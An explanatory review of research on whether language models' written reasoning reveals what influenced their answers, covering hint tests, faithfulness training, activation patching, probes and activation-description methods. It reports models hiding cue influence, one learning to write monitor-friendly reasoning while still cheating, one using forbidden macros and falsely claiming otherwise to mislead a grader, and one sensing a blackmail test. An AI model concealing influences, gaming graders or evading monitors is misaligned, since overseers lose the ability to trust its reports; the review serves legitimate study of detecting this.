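Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The cues changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little relation to model size.

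These rates come from a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the answer depended on the cue according to the reasoning. Young also used a second procedure, which accepted any response containing certain keywords and sent the rest to three other models. The two procedures disagreed most about cues that appeal to an expert:

| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three judges |
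|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All cues | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Young concludes that models acknowledge social pressure less often than cues that involve breaking rules. Only the Sonnet ratings support this, since the other procedure finds that models acknowledge expert opinion most often. One likely reason for the difference is that a model's reasoning can mention the expert's opinion and then argue for the answer on other grounds. A keyword search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a judge checking whether the answer depended on the opinion may not.

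The wording of the cue also affects how often a model acknowledges it. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and different criteria for an acknowledgement. The rate therefore depends on the cues and the judge as well as the model.

The test can also overstate unfaithfulness. Young ran each version of a question once, and a model unsure of its answer may switch just because the prompt has changed. If it switches at random among the other three options, it picks the cued one a third of the time. In those cases, the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful for leaving out a cue whose content had no effect. Repeating the question with an irrelevant sentence in place of the cue would show how often this happens.

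Like any flip rate, the test also misses influence too small to change the answer. If the colleague's note lowered the toy model's margin by 3 instead of 8, the test would discard the case, even though the note would have multiplied the odds of "Munich" over "Berlin" by about 20.

Readers who see only the final answer learn even less. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes the gap as suppression, but the prompts told the models to select exactly one answer, so a final answer may have contained little besides a letter.

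### Whether omissions make written reasoning useless

Barez and colleagues argue that researchers trust a model's written reasoning too much. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that this reasoning accurately describes the model's computation. The share was 40% among the 35 papers on medicine.

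They call the reasoning actively misleading when it rationalises an answer that a cue determined, but "lossy, not false" when it leaves out a shortcut that contributed to the answer alongside the stated steps. They do not conclude that the reasoning is useless. They also warn against reading too much into a good result on the hint test. A model that always acknowledges the cue may still leave out other causes of its answer, and its other steps may have had no effect.

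There are two arguments for using a model's written reasoning as evidence. First, monitoring does not require a full account of the model's reasons. A monitor that looks for cheating only needs the reasoning to contain some sign of it, and Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) found such signs when models exploited flaws in their training tasks. Second, a model may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing out intermediate steps. The reasoning is then part of the computation, because each new token depends on the text before it.

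Both arguments have limits. When Baker and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, it learned to write such reasoning while continuing to cheat. A reasoning step can also contribute to the answer in one problem but not in another, so Barez and colleagues recommend testing each kind of task separately.

One way to test whether a step mattered is to delete it and see whether the answer changes, which is leave-one-out applied to the model's own text. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 when researchers delete "144 = 12 × 12" from its working for the square root of 144, and they take this as a sign that the step had little effect. But the model also learned this fact in training, so the step and memory may be redundant in the same way as document A and memory.

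Omissions in a model's stated reasoning undermine its use as reassurance much more than its use as a warning, and the two sides disagree less once we separate these uses. If the reasoning states a plan to cheat, that is a good reason to investigate, even if the account is incomplete. But if the reasoning does not mention a cue, the reader cannot infer that the cue had no effect.

### Training models to write more informative reasoning

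Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn the hint test into a training method. They reward reasoning that lets a reader predict how the model would answer an altered question. With cues, the method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question with a cue, and the same question without it.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the cued question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer to the question without the cue.
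3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence openly. It has up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
4. Training makes the informative reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely. Examples count for more when the reasoning changed whether the simulator was right, compared with a prediction from the answer alone.

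The reward also penalises reasoning that wrongly attributes the answer to the cue. If the model would have given the same answer without the cue, such reasoning leads the simulator to the wrong prediction.

In one example, a user asked whether it was morally unacceptable to eat a husband's last doughnut and said they thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's view, then justified answering "no" by saying the offence was minor. After training, it gave reasons for answering "yes", wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's perspective, and answered "no". It was just as deferential as before, but a reader could now tell that the user's opinion decided the answer.

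On a dataset of logical entailment questions, training raised the share of cue-changed answers that the simulator detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning. Training also helped with kinds of cue it had not included.

It helped much less with cues that argue against an option, such as a comment marking one as incorrect. Hase and Potts measured this with a score that combines detection and false alarms:

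score = √[share of influenced cases detected × (1 − false alarm rate)]

For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favour an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that argue against one. Accuracy also rose by only about 2 percentage points when the altered questions were ordinary variations, such as asking for the least instead of the most. Training on cues did not improve predictions for these variations, nor did training on the variations improve predictions for cues. A model that has learned to report one kind of influence may therefore still leave out others.

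In the comparison with ordinary prompting, Qwen3-235B's reasoning became noticeably more informative, without any training, when the prompt described the simulation test. The model could therefore report some of the influences it usually left out. This makes it harder to attribute every omission to an inability to report, although it does not show that the model represented an omitted influence when it wrote the original reasoning.

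### Following an unmentioned suggestion through a model

The hint test uses only the model's inputs and outputs. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) combines an input edit with gradients, ablation and activation patching to find where a suggestion takes effect.

Researchers gave two models descriptions of personal conflicts and asked whether the writer of each description was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, the user first said they thought the writer was in the wrong but were curious about the model's view. The table gives the main results.

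| | Gemma-4-E4B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the suggestion | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy with the suggestion | 72.6% | 62.5% |
| Responses that explicitly acknowledged it | At least 4 of 500 | At least 113 of 500 |
| Correlation between attribution and ablation | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Shift recovered by patching question and filler tokens | 16.2% | 19.3% |

The acknowledgement counts are minimums because the researchers read only the responses that matched a few keywords. The counts also cover all responses to prompts with the suggestion, even those where it did not change the answer, so we cannot compare 4 in 500 with the rates from the hint test. Still, the responses often did not mention the suggestion, even though it lowered accuracy in both models.

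**Input edit.** Im and colleagues run the model on the same response twice, once after the prompt with the suggestion and once after the prompt without it. They keep the response fixed because two responses to the same prompt can differ in almost every word, which makes it hard to see what the suggestion changed. At every position, they compare the two sets of next-token probabilities using the KL divergence, which measures how far apart they are and is 0 if they are identical.

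**A learned edit to the activations.** They then train a small network that adds a vector to the residual stream at each token, about halfway through the model. Its goal is to make the model behave after one prompt as it would after the other. They measure success as

recovery = 1 − (average divergence with the edit / average divergence without it)

In the DeepSeek model, this recovered 47.8% of the shift. A network trained to reproduce the other run's activations instead of its output recovered only 20.4%, and in Gemma it moved the output further away. Activations that are more similar to the other run's do not necessarily have the same effects.

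**Gradients and ablation.** Integrated gradients divide the recovery among the edits at individual tokens by following the path from no edits to the full set. To check these scores, Im and colleagues removed ten edits from each response, one at a time, choosing the five with the largest scores and five at random. The scores were a reasonable guide to the effects of removal, with median correlations of 0.58 and 0.68. The size of an edit alone was a weaker guide, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.53. These figures all concern the edits that the added network makes, so they do not establish where the original model carries the suggestion.

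**Activation patching.** The high scores clustered on the tokens of the final question and on filler (line breaks, indentation and, in the DeepSeek model, punctuation). In Gemma, 29.5% of the four-space indents were among the top-scoring 5% of tokens in their response. Im and colleagues then removed the added network and copied the original model's activations at these positions from one run into the other. This recovered 16.2% of the shift in Gemma and 19.3% in the DeepSeek model, consistently more than patching the same number of random tokens did.

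Im and colleagues call this a substantial part of the suggestion's influence, but these positions leave more than 80% of the shift unexplained. The suggestion comes just before the question, so attention heads can copy information from it into the positions of the question's tokens, and later tokens can read it from there. It is less clear why indentation carries the information.

The patches also changed how the models described the situation. In one example, patching in activations from the run without the suggestion made Gemma more likely to write that the author felt "guilt" in response to an apology, and less likely to write "suspicious". A suggestion can therefore bias the reasons a model gives even when the model doesn't mention the suggestion.

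This is good evidence that the reasoning was incomplete, but not evidence of dishonesty. An activation at a line break can carry the suggestion's effect without representing the fact that the suggestion had an effect.

### Reading influence from activations

Calling a model dishonest requires knowing what it represents, but activation patching alone shows only that an activation affects the output. Other methods try to identify what activations represent. For example, researchers can train a classifier, called a probe, to predict a label from a model's activations.

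In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to detect motivated reasoning, in which a model argues for an answer that a hint has already determined. They compared the answers of three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters each, with and without the hint. They labelled a response motivated if the hint switched the model's answer to the hinted option, and aligned if the model would have chosen that option anyway. They kept only responses that did not mention the hint.

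A probe on the activations at the end of the reasoning separated the two cases better than GPT-5 nano did from the full text. A probe on the activations before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano. Probes at this earlier point could also distinguish motivated responses from all others, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.65 to 0.82.

The comparison favours the probes, because removing the responses that mention the hint also removes the clearest evidence from the text. GPT-5 nano is also a small model, and a stronger model reading the same text might do better. The probes may also be detecting something other than the hint's influence. These models often answer correctly without a hint, so aligned hints probably point to correct options more often than motivated hints do. A probe could therefore distinguish the two by reading whether the model represents the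 hinted option as correct. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features help to cause the behaviour.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. The probes were more than 86% accurate at the end of the reasoning for Qwen and Gemma. In one setting with Qwen, accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle and 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

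But accuracy was also high when the answer did not follow the hint. The hint is in the prompt, so its content can reach later activations whether or not it affects the answer. Similarly, a probe might decode "rye bread" from the toy model's activations even though document C has no effect. Decoding shows that information is available, which is closer to access than to reliance.

### Natural language autoencoders

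A probe can detect only what its labels define. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead train two copies of the model under study to produce free-form descriptions of its activations. One copy turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. As Anthropic explains, nobody can directly check which thoughts an activation encodes, so the researchers judge a description by how accurately the activation can be rebuilt from it. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

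One safety test checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer after it learned that he planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the prompt, so a single sentence like this is weak evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether such descriptions appear when they should. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware of a test if any one description referred to a test. Even rare errors could produce many false positives under this rule, but only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions counted as aware. Responses counted as aware more often in test scenarios, and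 less often when the researchers made those scenarios more realistic, even in responses that hardly ever mentioned a test. This supports the conclusion that the model represented that it was being tested without writing it, but does not show that this belief caused the model to decline to blackmail the engineer.

### Interventions on decoded beliefs

To show that a model used a decoded belief, researchers have to change the belief and check whether the model's behaviour changes too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a small experiment. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number.

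The descriptions of the model's activations stated that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions, turned the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they added a random vector. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so a direct push towards certain words does not easily explain the result.

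This is much stronger evidence of use than decoding alone, but it has the limits of other interventions on activations. The researchers chose the strength of the added vector, and a strong enough vector could act through a route the model did not originally use. They also describe the model's behaviour on this prompt as brittle. Copying the activation from a run whose prompt actually penalises even numbers would be a useful check, because that value occurs naturally.

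Two further cases come closer to dishonesty. In one, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although it was instructed to report results accurately. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model wrote the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate gradient-based analysis supported this account, since the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that result more than on the tool's.

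In the other case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited them and added a line to its script falsely stating that it had used none. In the descriptions of its activations, that line was a way to mislead a grader. This case fits the definition of dishonesty best because the activations apparently represented both the truth and the purpose of the false statement. However, the evidence for that purpose comes from descriptions that can be wrong. One test would be to remove the representation of the grader and check whether the model still writes the false line.

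### Why written reasoning may become less informative

These methods matter more if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted towards present-day safety work partly for this reason. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of one of its newer models is harder to monitor than that of an earlier one. Lindsey adds that investigations of real incidents, including attempts by models to cover up prohibited actions, often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which parts of its prompt drove its decision.

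Reading activations does not yet solve the problem. Im and colleagues cite work by Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2026) in which tools that read activations did not improve predictions of how a model would respond to altered prompts beyond what the written reasoning allowed. This finding fits poorly with Mirtaheri and Belkin's results for probes, perhaps because their probes were trained on labelled examples of the exact behaviour and worked only on responses that left the hint out. Developers should test such tools on the kind of influence they want to detect.

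### "Nothing else influenced the answer"

The hardest claim to support is that a model's stated reasons are its only reasons. One well-controlled intervention can show that a document or suggestion influenced an answer, but to show that nothing else did, a developer would have to rule out every other influence, including those nobody has thought to test.

The hint test covers only the cues that researchers add. If the reasoning does not mention another cue, that does not show the cue was absent, because Gemma's reasoning rarely mentioned a suggestion that lowered the model's accuracy. Searching the whole model with activation patching would not reveal every other influence, because an influence present in both prompts, such as a habit from training, cancels out.

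A null result from an intervention does not rule out an influence either, because redundancy or a backup mechanism can hide it. Even when researchers know that an influence exists, they may trace only part of it. Im and colleagues added the suggestion themselves, but the positions they identified accounted for less than a fifth of its effect.

A developer can support the narrower claim that no cue on a stated list changes the answer on a given kind of prompt, but this still requires many trials. If a cue changes none of the answers to 300 independently sampled prompts, the true rate at which it changes answers could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Measuring the margin instead of the answer would also reveal influences too small to change what the model writes, but only for the cues on the list.
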